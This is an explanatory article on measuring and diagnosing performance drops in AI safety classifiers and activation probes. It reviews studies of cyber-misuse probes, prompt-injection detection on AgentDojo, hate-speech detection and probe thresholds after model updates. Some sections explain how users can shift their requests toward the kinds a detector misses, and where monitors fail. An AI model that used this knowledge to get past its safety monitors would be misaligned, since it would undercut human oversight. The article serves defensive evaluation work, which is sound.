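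Embeddings can make the weights useless. Llama Guard 3 represents each item with 4,096 numbers, from which a logistic regression can almost always separate 2,000 old requests from 2,000 new ones perfectly, even if both sets come from the same source. Leong used weights to adjust a method that gives each request a set of possible labels, and found that they collapsed in this way for three of four safety classifiers. On traffic that had changed over time, reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of sets that contained the right label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for another classifier, ShieldGemma.

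Leong compared mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference set, so some of the separation was real. An owner can check for overfitting by testing the membership model on requests it wasn't trained on. If its AUC on those requests is close to 0.5, the perfect separation came from overfitting. If it is close to 1, the two samples hardly overlap and weighting can't make them comparable.

*DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, notes that a detectable shift between the samples may leave performance unchanged, while a small increase in abuse aimed at one group may matter even if the overall mix barely changes. An audit therefore needs a separate row for each rare but serious category.

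Some relevant facts are not in the text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a racial slur. Even human annotators find it hard to judge whether the slur is toxic without knowing who is speaking. If a forum's membership changes, the same sentence may be toxic more often than before. An analyst who matches only on text will see an outcome shift, just as the unrecorded symptom looked like model failure in the hospital example.

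### Rare positives

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a membership model fitted to all traffic describes harmless requests almost entirely. It could show two months of traffic as nearly identical even if the harmful requests have changed completely.

The owner should therefore make separate comparisons for harmful and harmless requests, because the mix of harmful requests affects the true-positive rate and the mix of harmless requests affects the false-positive rate. Harmful requests are scarce even with the sampling methods described earlier, so the data may support dividing them into only three to five broad kinds.

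Separating the classes by label shows whether the detector flags similar harmful requests as often as before, but not whether reviewers now count different requests as harmful.

### A policy that changes

Suppose a detector catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test set. The company then bans something it used to allow, so another 100 requests in the set now count as harmful, and the detector catches 20 of them. Its true-positive rate falls from 90% to 84% (920 of 1,100), although neither the detector nor the requests have changed.

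Sandoval and Topcu tested such a change with a rule that makes it a violation for an AI system to agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two classifiers that had not been trained on this rule caught a share of its violations about 12 percentage points lower than for the rules they had been trained on. A third classifier, which had been trained on the rule, caught 91% of the violations.

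To remove this effect, the owner can mix the old and new samples and have the same reviewers label them all under the current policy, without telling them which sample each request came from. If the old sample's true-positive rate falls after relabelling, that part of the drop comes from the policy or the reviewers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly warns that test scores for the company's language models are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, because policies, graders and datasets change.

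A language model can do much of the relabelling, but its errors matter more when positives are rare. The model that Sandoval and Topcu used as a judge agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items in two safety datasets. Suppose a judge recognises every harmful request but also marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would mark 298 as harmful, and 198 of those labels would be wrong. People should therefore check the cases the judge marks as harmful and a sample of the rest.

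### What a first-stage filter leaves behind

Running a large model on every request is expensive, so companies often use a cheaper classifier to select which requests a better one checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer quickly rejected most negatives and left ambiguous cases for later layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage.

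The filter narrows the second stage's case mix, much as a family doctor's referrals narrow the range of patients at a hospital. The comparison with referral is an inference, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose traffic contains 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, of which 990 closely resemble harmful ones. The second stage always ranks harmful requests above the other 8,910 harmless ones, but ranks them above the close ones in only 80% of pairs. At its threshold, it catches 70 harmful requests and wrongly flags 99 of the close ones. The company now adds a filter that removes exactly the 8,910 easy requests:

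| Second stage | On all traffic | Behind the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 41% | 41% |

The second stage flags the same 169 requests in both columns. An owner who compared the second stage's AUC in testing (0.98) and production (0.80) would see a large drop, even though the classifier had not changed.

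Cunningham and colleagues set their second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations if it saw all of them. If a filter sent it only 10% of those conversations, including all the ones the second stage would flag, the second stage would flag 1% of what it received.

For a fair comparison, the owner should put the development cases through the same filter before measuring the second stage. The owner should also recalibrate the second stage on the filtered cases. For example, suppose 30 of every 100 requests with a score of 0.3 are harmful. If the filter removes 40 of the 70 harmless ones and none of the harmful ones, half of the remaining requests with that score are harmful.

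Harmful requests that the filter wrongly removes never reach the second stage, so the owner also has to measure the whole system. Multiplying the two stages' published true-positive rates may not give the rate for the whole system, because the two may have been measured on different kinds of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a true-positive rate of 96% for a filter that sends biology conversations to a monitor, and 84% for the monitor. The filter's rate covers all biology conversations, including harmless ones, while the monitor's comes from a test set of borderline cases and an earlier monitor's misses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the true-positive rate of the two stages together.

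### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company's detector caught 87.5% of harmful requests in testing and catches 70.2% in production. The company draws a sample from each period. The same reviewers label both samples under the current policy and sort the harmful requests into three kinds.

| Kind of harmful request | Share in development | Share in deployment | Detected in development | Detected in deployment |
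|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 70% | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 40% | 80% | 78% |
| Close to legitimate work | 10% | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 70.2% |

With the deployment mix and the development detection rates, the detector would catch (0.3 × 95%) + (0.4 × 80%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 75.5%. With the development mix and the deployment detection rates, it would catch (0.7 × 95%) + (0.2 × 78%) + (0.1 × 35%) = 85.6%. This gives two ways to split the drop of 17.3 points:

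| | Change the mix first | Change the rates first |
|---|---|---|
| Case-mix effect | 12.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Model failure | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |

The order matters because the kinds that became more common are also the ones the detector now catches less often. In both orders, case mix accounts for most of the drop. The company would regain the 5.3 points on current traffic by restoring the old detection rates.

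Next, the company should check how much of the failure could be chance. If each sample contains 1,000 harmful requests, the fall from 50% to 35% is based on 100 requests before and 300 after. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so it is probably real. The fall from 80% to 78% has a standard error of 3.5 points and could easily be chance. If we treat the shares as known, the 95% interval for the 5.3 points of failure runs from about 1 to 10 points.

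### A finer change in case mix

The fall in detection rate from 50% to 35% among requests close to legitimate work may also come from a change in case mix, one within that group that the three kinds are too broad to show. Suppose the detector has always caught 60% of these requests when they are in English and 20% when they are in other languages. If the English share of the group fell from 75% to 37.5%, its detection rate would fall from 50% to 35% with no change in the rate for either language. The part of the drop attributed to model failure would then shrink from 5.3 points to the 0.8 that comes from ambiguous requests.

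The company can test this by splitting the group by language, length or topic and comparing the rates again. If the detection rate has fallen by a similar amount in every part, those characteristics don't explain the drop.

But the company can split requests into too many kinds. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time unless someone changes them. If such a detector catches fewer harmful requests of one kind, either the texts within that kind have changed or reviewers are counting different texts as harmful. With a fine enough description of the texts, any change in them counts as a change in case mix. The company should therefore choose the kinds before it sees the results, and stop splitting when the groups become too small to compare.

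The company can also refit the detector. It trains a copy, or a probe on the detector's internal activations, using some of the newly labelled requests, and tests it on the rest at the same false-positive rate. As with the refitted AUC, a large improvement means the original detector was using the text poorly. If there is no large improvement, the company may need information beyond the text, such as the account's history.

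Refitting worked in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment with the added rule. On one of their two datasets, probes trained on examples of the new policy brought the two weaker classifiers to within 1.8 points of their detection rates on the original rules, so the classifiers' internal activations already contained most of the information needed to apply the new policy.

The company should also run both versions on old requests of the same kind, because refitting can succeed even when the weakness isn't new. If the refitted version is much better on those too, the original detector was already using the text poorly in development, and part of the drop may come from receiving more of the requests it always missed.

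### When users choose what the detector misses

Users of an AI system can see which requests get through and send more like them, whereas patients' symptoms don't depend on which ones a model is bad at recognising. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* says that good results on its test don't indicate robustness to people who deliberately try to avoid detection.

Suppose the detector in the audit keeps its development detection rates of 95% for openly harmful requests, 80% for ambiguous ones and 50% for those close to legitimate work. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, it misses 35, 40 and 50 from these groups, respectively. If everyone it blocks gives up and everyone it misses continues, the mix becomes 28%, 32% and 40%. The overall detection rate then falls from 87.5% to 72.2%, much as it fell after the bans in the earlier example.

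The calculation assigns all of this drop to case mix. Under van Amsterdam's definition, the drop counts as model failure if "harmful" refers to the user's intention, because harmful requests now look different. Both descriptions fit the events. But the mix changed because the detector had a weakness, so it would be wrong to draw the usual conclusion from a case-mix effect, that a valid model was given harder cases. Fixing the weakness would remove the reason for the change.

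An owner can look for signs that users are adapting to the detector. In the audit, the share of openly harmful requests fell by more than half, the share of ambiguous ones doubled, and the share close to legitimate work tripled. The largest increases were in the kinds of request that the detector misses most often, as would happen if users were choosing requests to evade it. A new coding product could produce the same pattern, but it would probably also increase harmless requests of the same kinds. Account histories can also show whether people changed what they sent after the detector blocked them. These checks are inferred from how such users would behave and have not been tested.

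The overall detection rate is a poor target when users choose their requests. If users could switch freely between kinds of request, the overall rate would move towards the rate for the kind the classifier detects least often, which is 50% in development and 35% in deployment. Users want particular things and can't always switch, so the overall rate should lie between that lowest rate and the average for the original mix. Tracking the rate for each kind avoids guessing how far the mix will move.

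Test sets built from a model's past mistakes create a similar problem. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two older language models refuse fewer harmful requests than the new one on prompts written to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says that this is expected and that the older models' results don't represent their performance on real traffic.

The same selection can distort a comparison of two detectors. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated. On a test set made only of the first detector's misses, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good on ordinary traffic. Past misses are useful for training a replacement, but the owner needs a separate random sample to find out whether the replacement is better overall.

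## What do published tests of safety classifiers show?

Published tests include clear examples of both case-mix effects and model failure, but many report a drop in performance without enough detail to explain it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, is the most informative because it gives separate error rates for different kinds of prompt.

### Google DeepMind's test of cyber-misuse detectors

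The researchers wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, for help with cyberattacks. They compared probes with language models prompted to classify the same text. Hard negatives matter a lot here because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Apart from two sets of attacks written to evade detection, the tests used seven kinds of prompt:

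| Kind of prompt | Contents | Used in training | Used to choose the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Everyday requests, all about coding in the test set | Yes | Yes |
| Hard negatives, short | Harmless security questions, such as how a past breach happened | Yes | No |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | Conversations about security that never become malicious | Yes | No |
| Ordinary, long | Coding requests padded with public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | No | No |
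| Attacks, short | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens, chosen by security experts | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks, multi-turn | Conversations that become malicious over several turns | Yes | No |
| Attacks, long | Harmful requests placed before, after or among public code | No | No |

The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on a separate validation set. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The formula also gave hard negatives a small weight, but the validation set contained none, so they did not affect the threshold.

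These weights affect both error rates. An earlier version gave missed attacks a fifth of the later weight. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, then flagged 3.36% of short hard negatives and missed 19.49% of short attacks. With the later weights, it flagged 10.07% and missed 9.98%. An owner who compares two periods should therefore first check that nobody has moved the threshold.

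The table shows six of the 16 classifiers. AlphaEvolve is Google's automated system for designing programs. The rolling-window probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score.

| Classifier | Ordinary, short: flagged | Hard negatives, short: flagged | Hard negatives, multi-turn: flagged | Ordinary, long: flagged | Attacks, short: missed | Attacks, multi-turn: missed | Attacks, long: missed |
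|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 13.51% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 20.85% | 13.42% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.37% | 6.56% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 32.05% | 4.76% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% |
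| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% |

### More hard negatives, same classifier

The prompted version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.09% of short hard negatives. Its overall false-positive rate on short harmless prompts therefore depends on how many of them are hard negatives:

- With 1% hard negatives: (0.99 × 0.3%) + (0.01 × 14.09%) = 0.44%
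- With 5% hard negatives: (0.95 × 0.3%) + (0.05 × 14.09%) = 0.99%

In a million harmless prompts, false alarms would rise from about 4,400 to 9,900. The increase is due entirely to the change in case mix, because the classifier's behavior on each kind of prompt is unchanged.

The second figure is uncertain because it probably comes from a small test set. The study doesn't give the number of hard negatives, but nearly all the published percentages fit a set of 149. With that many prompts, the 95% interval for the 14.09% is about 9% to 21%, so the overall rate with 5% hard negatives could be about 0.8% to 1.3%. An owner would also need to check that the hard negatives in their own traffic resemble the ones Google's experts chose.

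A different classifier may perform better on the new case mix even if the old one has not deteriorated. The AlphaEvolve probe flags only 5.37% of the same hard negatives, but misses 1.2 percentage points more of the short attacks. Replacing the classifier could therefore help if hard negatives became more common.

Other studies also find that false positive rates depend heavily on the kind of harmless prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from one academic test and 26.05% from a harder one. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness to attack, so the researchers mainly attribute the false positives to the classifier's limited ability.

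The same change in traffic can affect two classifiers very differently. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the gap between the share of harmful prompts that a guard model blocks and the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. When the harmless prompts were hard rather than ordinary, the gap fell from 87 percentage points to 22 for one text guard, but only from 80 to 71 for another.

A classifier's false alarm rate can depend on which stage of a system it checks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe robot tasks when it checked what the robot perceived and 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. The researchers suggest that the action verbs in a detailed plan seem riskier out of context. Moving the classifier from perception to planning would therefore raise false alarms sharply, even if the robot's tasks stayed the same.

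### A probe that failed on long prompts

The attention probe misses 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of long ones, probably because it takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 90 tokens is one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so even small weights on the other tokens can together outweigh it.

The long attacks use different harmful requests from the short ones, but harder requests can't explain the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the long attacks than of the short ones. The rolling-window probe missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, although it too was trained only on shorter prompts.

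When the researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed 1.34% of long attacks. This result corresponds to the refitted AUC in clinical studies. The model's activations already contained the signal, but the first probe didn't use it. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for probe designs that didn't require it.

The threshold may have been part of the problem. The first probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which would happen if it gave all long prompts low scores. If so, a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught many of the attacks. The study gives no AUCs for these tests, so the published figures don't show whether the probe still ranked long attacks above harmless long prompts.

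The methods described earlier would attribute this drop to different causes. Cai and colleagues' method would attribute it to less familiar cases, which are part of the case-mix effect, because the probe's training data contained no long prompts. A benchmark based on the probe's own probabilities would attribute it to model failure if the probe gave very low probabilities to attacks. In either case, the owner should not conclude that the classifier is sound and the cases are just harder, because other classifiers handle the same cases well.

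For example, suppose long prompts rise from none to 10% of attacks. This change in case mix makes the task harder for the first attention probe, whose overall miss rate rises from 10.0% to 17.8%, but easier for the probe trained on long prompts, whose overall miss rate falls from 9.4% to 8.6%.

The attention probe misses 35.91% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also flags far fewer multi-turn hard negatives (3.28% compared with 19.67%). Because the false-positive rates differ, these results don't show whether the probe's scores contain less information. That would require comparing the miss rates at the same false-positive rate.

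Probes can also fail when developers update the underlying language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem.

### From synthetic conversations to realistic ones

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes meant to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a user asking a chatbot for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which an AI system uses software tools.

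The AUC was above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged about 0.916 on the outside datasets. The texts differed in many ways, including length. The synthetic examples averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804.

Some of the drop was model failure that the researchers could repair. They took the probes trained on synthetic data and trained them further on examples from the outside datasets. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Training on the synthetic data first still helped when 256 new examples were available.

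The researchers could measure this gain on only four of the six datasets, because the other two had no examples set aside for training. One of those two was the mental health collection, where the probes did worse than nearly all the language models they were compared with, including small models that the probes beat elsewhere. Since other classifiers do better on these posts, the posts can't simply be too hard to classify. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why the probes did so poorly there.

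Other parts of the drop may come from the labels or from missing information. GPT-4o labelled all the data, which rules out a change of labeller. But in a small check, two human annotators agreed only 58% of the time on prompts from Aya Redteaming, a collection that often depends on cultural knowledge, compared with 85% on doctors' reports. In the conversations with tools, the stakes sometimes depended on facts outside the text. For example, a routine request for a share price can be high-stakes if an AI system is giving a finance company real-time trading information.

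The AUC in real use would probably be lower than 0.916, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test data. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes from 1 to 10 and dropped everything rated 4 to 7. In the five-group example used earlier, dropping the three middle groups raises the AUC from 0.82 to 0.90 without any change in the model. Even on the filtered data, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones.

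The published results don't include a model-based AUC. Other researchers could calculate one from the public code and data, but they would have to recalibrate the probes' scores first, because the scores were too low on most datasets and the size of the error varied.

### Llama Guard 3 and a changed task

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to check AI agents' actions. On a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, it flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions and 10% of the users'.

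The false-positive rate hardly changed, so a different threshold is unlikely to explain the drop. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it either. AgentDojo supplied only 35 attackers' instructions, but the 95% interval for the detection rate is still about 38% to 70%, well below 85%.

However, the task had changed. The hand-made collection contains tool calls that break stated policies, for example by sending private information to an unapproved recipient. AgentDojo's labels depend on who gave the instruction. A request to transfer money is legitimate if it comes from the user and a violation if an attacker planted it in a web page or email. Ray gave the classifier only the text of each instruction, not its source.

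General-purpose language models also did worse on AgentDojo. Ray asked several of them to rate the risk of each item from 0 to 100. Between the hand-made collection and AgentDojo, the AUC fell from 0.98 to about 0.81 for a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.998 to about 0.81 for the version with 32 billion. When unrelated classifiers all do worse on a new test, the cause is more likely to be the test than a fault in any one of them.

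In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted data in the other. A classifier that saw only the action could do no better than guess. Given the source as well, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. A detector of this kind of attack therefore needs to know the source of an instruction and be able to use that information.

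Splitting the fall from 85% to 54% into a case-mix effect and model failure would be misleading, because both explanations assume that the label means the same thing in the two data sets. Ray attributes the fall to the classifier being designed to detect harmful content, which makes it only partly suited to enforcing rules for agents. The models agreed with each other on risk more than they agreed with AgentDojo's labels, but Ray cautions that this does not prove the cause.

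### Hate speech in a representative day of tweets

Many of these tests use prompts that researchers selected or wrote. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The samples include 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

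The tested detectors had a mean average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on test sentences designed to check particular abilities. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds and, like precision at a single threshold, depends on prevalence. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of positives, which averaged only 0.7% in these tweets.

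Prevalence alone could explain much of the gap. Tonneau and colleagues found that, in most samples, moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 10% of tweets would find between 70% and 90% of the hate. If a detector finds 80% this way and 0.7% of tweets are hateful, its false-positive rate is about 9.5% and its precision is 5.6%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, its precision would be 89% on a test set that was half hate.

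The mix of negatives also appears to be harder. Offensive but non-hateful tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. These non-hateful tweets often share swear words with hate speech and made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample.

The hateful tweets also differed from those in academic datasets. Political hate was much more common in two thirds of the samples, and in ten of the 12 it was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the detectors missed. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic data more closely matched those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. This correlation may partly reflect prevalence, since India had both the highest average precision (42.9%) and the most hate speech (1.7% of tweets).

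Differences in how hate speech was defined may also have affected the results. On Nigerian tweets, a detector built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the Nigerian detector did better because its training labels used much the same definition of hate speech as the test labels. Only 0.3% of the 20,000 tweets in the Nigerian sample were hateful, so the exact figures are uncertain.

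The average precision figures alone can't separate these causes, so someone would have to rerun the detectors on the public data and report true-positive and false-positive rates for each kind of tweet.

### Which results can be split

Reports from production can be even less detailed. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that gives a second opinion on users flagged by a simpler system. Its developers say that it clears 20% of the first system's false positives and that its gains have not degraded over several months of use. For compliance reasons, they leave out the exact thresholds, traffic volumes, confidence intervals and results for each channel. If the gains shrank, an outsider could not tell whether the model had failed or the first system had started sending it harder cases.

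Monitoring for shifts can detect a change in traffic, but it doesn't measure performance, so it doesn't fill this gap. Leong tested alarms on four safety classifiers. The alarms detected a change in traffic in 91.5% of runs, or 86.8% after excluding runs in which a parallel stream of unchanged traffic also set off an alarm.

| Test | What an analyst can separate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | The effect of any new mix of the kinds of prompt tested, and the gain from training on long prompts | AUCs and the distribution of scores |
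| McKenzie and colleagues | The gain from retraining on four datasets | A model-based or reweighted AUC, which the public data would allow |
| Ray | Nothing reliable for Llama Guard 3, because the labels follow different rules | The two kinds of violation labelled under one policy |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Nothing from average precision alone | True-positive and false-positive rates for each kind of tweet |
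| *SIRF* | Nothing | Thresholds, volumes and results by type of traffic |

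## Can a classifier fail while its AUC stays the same?

Yes, a classifier can fail while its AUC stays the same. A deployed classifier acts on whether each score reaches a threshold, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that changing the scores doesn't affect AUC if their order stays the same. Scores can therefore cross the threshold and change the classifier's decisions without changing its AUC. An owner who investigates only when AUC falls would miss this failure.

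### Adding 1.3 to every score

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The owner sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless requests.

An update then adds 1.3 to every score. Harmless requests that used to score at least 1.03, about 15% of them, now reach the threshold. In 100,000 harmless requests, false alarms rise from about 1,000 to 15,000. AUC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful requests also rose by 1.3.

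| Change to every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.983 |

The downward shift is harder to spot in use. False alarms almost disappear, so users have less to complain about, while the detector misses about three quarters of the harmful requests.

### A threshold that was wrong on arrival

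Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe an example of this problem from a London breast-screening trial in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Google's mammography system ran at two screening services without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds on mammograms from around 2016. On mammograms from late 2023 and early 2024, its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older data. But it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

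After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well above their target of staying within two percentage points of the human reader's.

Kelly and colleagues list newer X-ray machines and differences in the women screened (case mix) among the possible causes. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

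Scoring the same cases twice removes this uncertainty. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a public collection of prompts that Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, had scored in 2020. In February 2023, Perspective's average toxicity score for the same texts was 34% lower. A website that had kept its old threshold would have removed fewer comments, even if its users had written the same comments as before.

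### Updating the model beneath a probe

A probe is especially exposed to this problem because it reads the internal activations of a language model that its owner may replace. In November 2026, Shire and Kim measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train a probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using the old language model's activations.
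2. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts.
3. Replace the language model with its updated version, and leave the probe and threshold alone.
4. Run the same test prompts through both versions, and compare the results.

Shire and Kim tested 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested two of these updates on a second collection of prompts, which gave 18 test cells. They say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half.

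The false-positive rate rose most when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the basic version. It went from 1.01% to 15.12%, almost exactly as in the normal-score example, while AUC fell by 0.0058. No other cell had a larger change in AUC, up or down.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before | Harmful prompts flagged, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
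|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, basic to instruction-following | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, basic to instruction-following | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both basic | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

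The ratios are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15.12 ÷ 1.01.

Case mix can't explain any of these changes, because the prompts were the same before and after each update. Tests on new traffic can't rule it out in this way. Under the definition used for splitting a drop, the whole change is model failure. This includes the cases where the probe caught more harmful prompts than before, because it no longer had the 1% false-positive rate its owner had chosen.

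In the study's first phase, the probe failed closed in eight of nine cells. In the second, it failed closed in two of nine and open in one. Most first-phase updates turned a basic model into an instruction-following one, while most second-phase updates started from a model that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update, because the phases also differed in how the models received the prompts and in how the researchers chose the updates.

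In both second-phase cells that failed closed, the release also changed the text that surrounds each prompt, such as default instructions to the model. The users' prompts were still identical, but the experiment doesn't show whether the new weights or the new surrounding text moved the scores.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves. The false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target after 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. This is preliminary, since they did only one training run on each dataset, but it means that an update meant to make a model safer could raise the false-positive rate of the probe that monitors it.

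### Mean and spread explain most of the change

An update can widen the spread of scores as well as shift them. In the normal-score example, suppose the mean harmless score rises by 0.8 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.8) / 1.5 = 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, and 15% of harmless requests exceed it. The shift alone would have raised that share to only 6%.

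Shire and Kim tested how much of the real changes these two numbers explain. They took each harmless prompt's old score and rescaled it to the new mean and spread:

predicted score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × new spread / old spread

They then counted how many predicted scores reached the old threshold. In the second phase, they applied this method to 63 combinations of update and layer, fixing their prediction before they saw the scores. The calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 combinations, compared with 46 when they used only the mean.

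Many of those 63 hardly moved, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 where the false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full calculation was close for 17, and the version that uses only the mean was close for nine. Because the calculation needs the updated model's scores, it can explain a change but can't forecast what an update will do.

### Three kinds of check

The owner of a probe can check an update by looking at the ranking, any change in the distribution of scores, or the false-positive rate itself. Shire and Kim compared these checks on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer from the first phase. A combination is labelled damaged in the table if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. On an average division of the prompts, about 103 of the combinations were damaged.

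| Check | What triggers an alarm | Damaged cells flagged, of 103 | Undamaged cells cleared, of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUC falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70 | 2 (2%) | 53 (100%) |
| General distribution shift | A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds that the harmless scores have changed | 100 (97%) | 29 (54%) |
| Estimated false-positive rate | The rate implied by the mean and spread of the harmless scores doubles or halves | 95 (92%) | 48 (90%) |
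| Counted false-positive rate | The share of stored harmless prompts above the threshold doubles or halves | 96 (94%) | 47 (89%) |

The ranking check missed nearly all of the damaged cells. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, flagged almost half of the undamaged ones. It detects differences anywhere in the scores, including far below the threshold, where they don't change any decisions.

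Estimating the rate requires assuming that the scores are roughly normal, which lets every stored prompt contribute to the estimate. Counting the prompts above the threshold doesn't require this assumption, but at a 1% target there are only about ten of them in 1,000. The two methods performed about equally well.

About two thirds of these cells were damaged, which makes false alarms look rare. If only 10 of every 100 updates damaged the threshold and both tests kept the same error rates, the estimated-rate check would flag about nine of those 10 and about nine of the other 90, so half its alarms would be false. The general test would flag about 51 updates, 10 of them correctly.

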